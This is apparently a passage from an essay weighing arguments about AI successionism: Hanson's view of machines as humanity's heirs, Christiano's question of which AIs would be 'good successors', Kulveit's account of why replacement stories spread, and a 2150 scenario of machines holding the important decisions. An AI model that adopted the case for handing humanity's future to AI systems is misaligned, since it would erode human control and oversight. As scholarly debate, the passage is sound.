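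The people of 50,000 years ago did not have to share the world with us, but fast machine generations would bring as much change as the past 50,000 years did within the lifetimes of people alive now. A parent can be glad that the next generation will be different and still object to being pushed aside at forty. Hanson expects humans to retire rich, but that depends on how well their property is protected.

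In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano questions the comparison of AIs to children and suggests that they could just as well resemble the companies we create. Optimists imagine our automated children filling the universe with their own strange kind of art. He finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo filling it with a strange kind of profit-seeking. Companies are also products of our civilisation and use our ideas, but few people would want to leave them everything.

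Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if handing it control of the future would be reasonable, and he thinks some AIs might qualify even if they didn't share our aims. He considers it an important open question which ones would. But he warns against deciding by sympathy, because companies can design a machine to seem lovable whatever it is like inside. An AI could also deserve kind treatment without being a good successor.

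This objection is stronger against trained AI systems than against emulations, which would start out with human memories, friendships and jokes. It also matters whether machines have experiences. Bostrom has described an advanced economy with nobody conscious in it as a Disneyland with no children. Hanson's mind children would be poor heirs if they felt nothing, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine feels anything.

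In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit asks why the belief that AI should replace us might spread whether or not it is true. He argues that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, especially for people building AI, and that a story in which replacement is noble or inevitable relieves the pain and lets them carry on. He therefore expects such stories to keep appearing and spreading.

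Kulveit's account is a good reason for AI developers to distrust their own enthusiasm. It doesn't show that Hanson is wrong, since people can believe true things for comforting reasons, and frightening stories about AI spread easily too. It also doesn't fit Hanson well, because he was writing about machines replacing human workers long before there was an AI industry to defend.

Suppose that in 2150 machines do nearly all the work and make the important decisions, while a few billion humans live comfortably on their investments. Hanson would have been right about what happened, and so would Kulveit and colleagues, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say they had never looked that far ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues would record no existential catastrophe, but Kulveit and colleagues would say one had happened decades earlier. Hanson would see the machines as humanity's descendants, now grown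 up.
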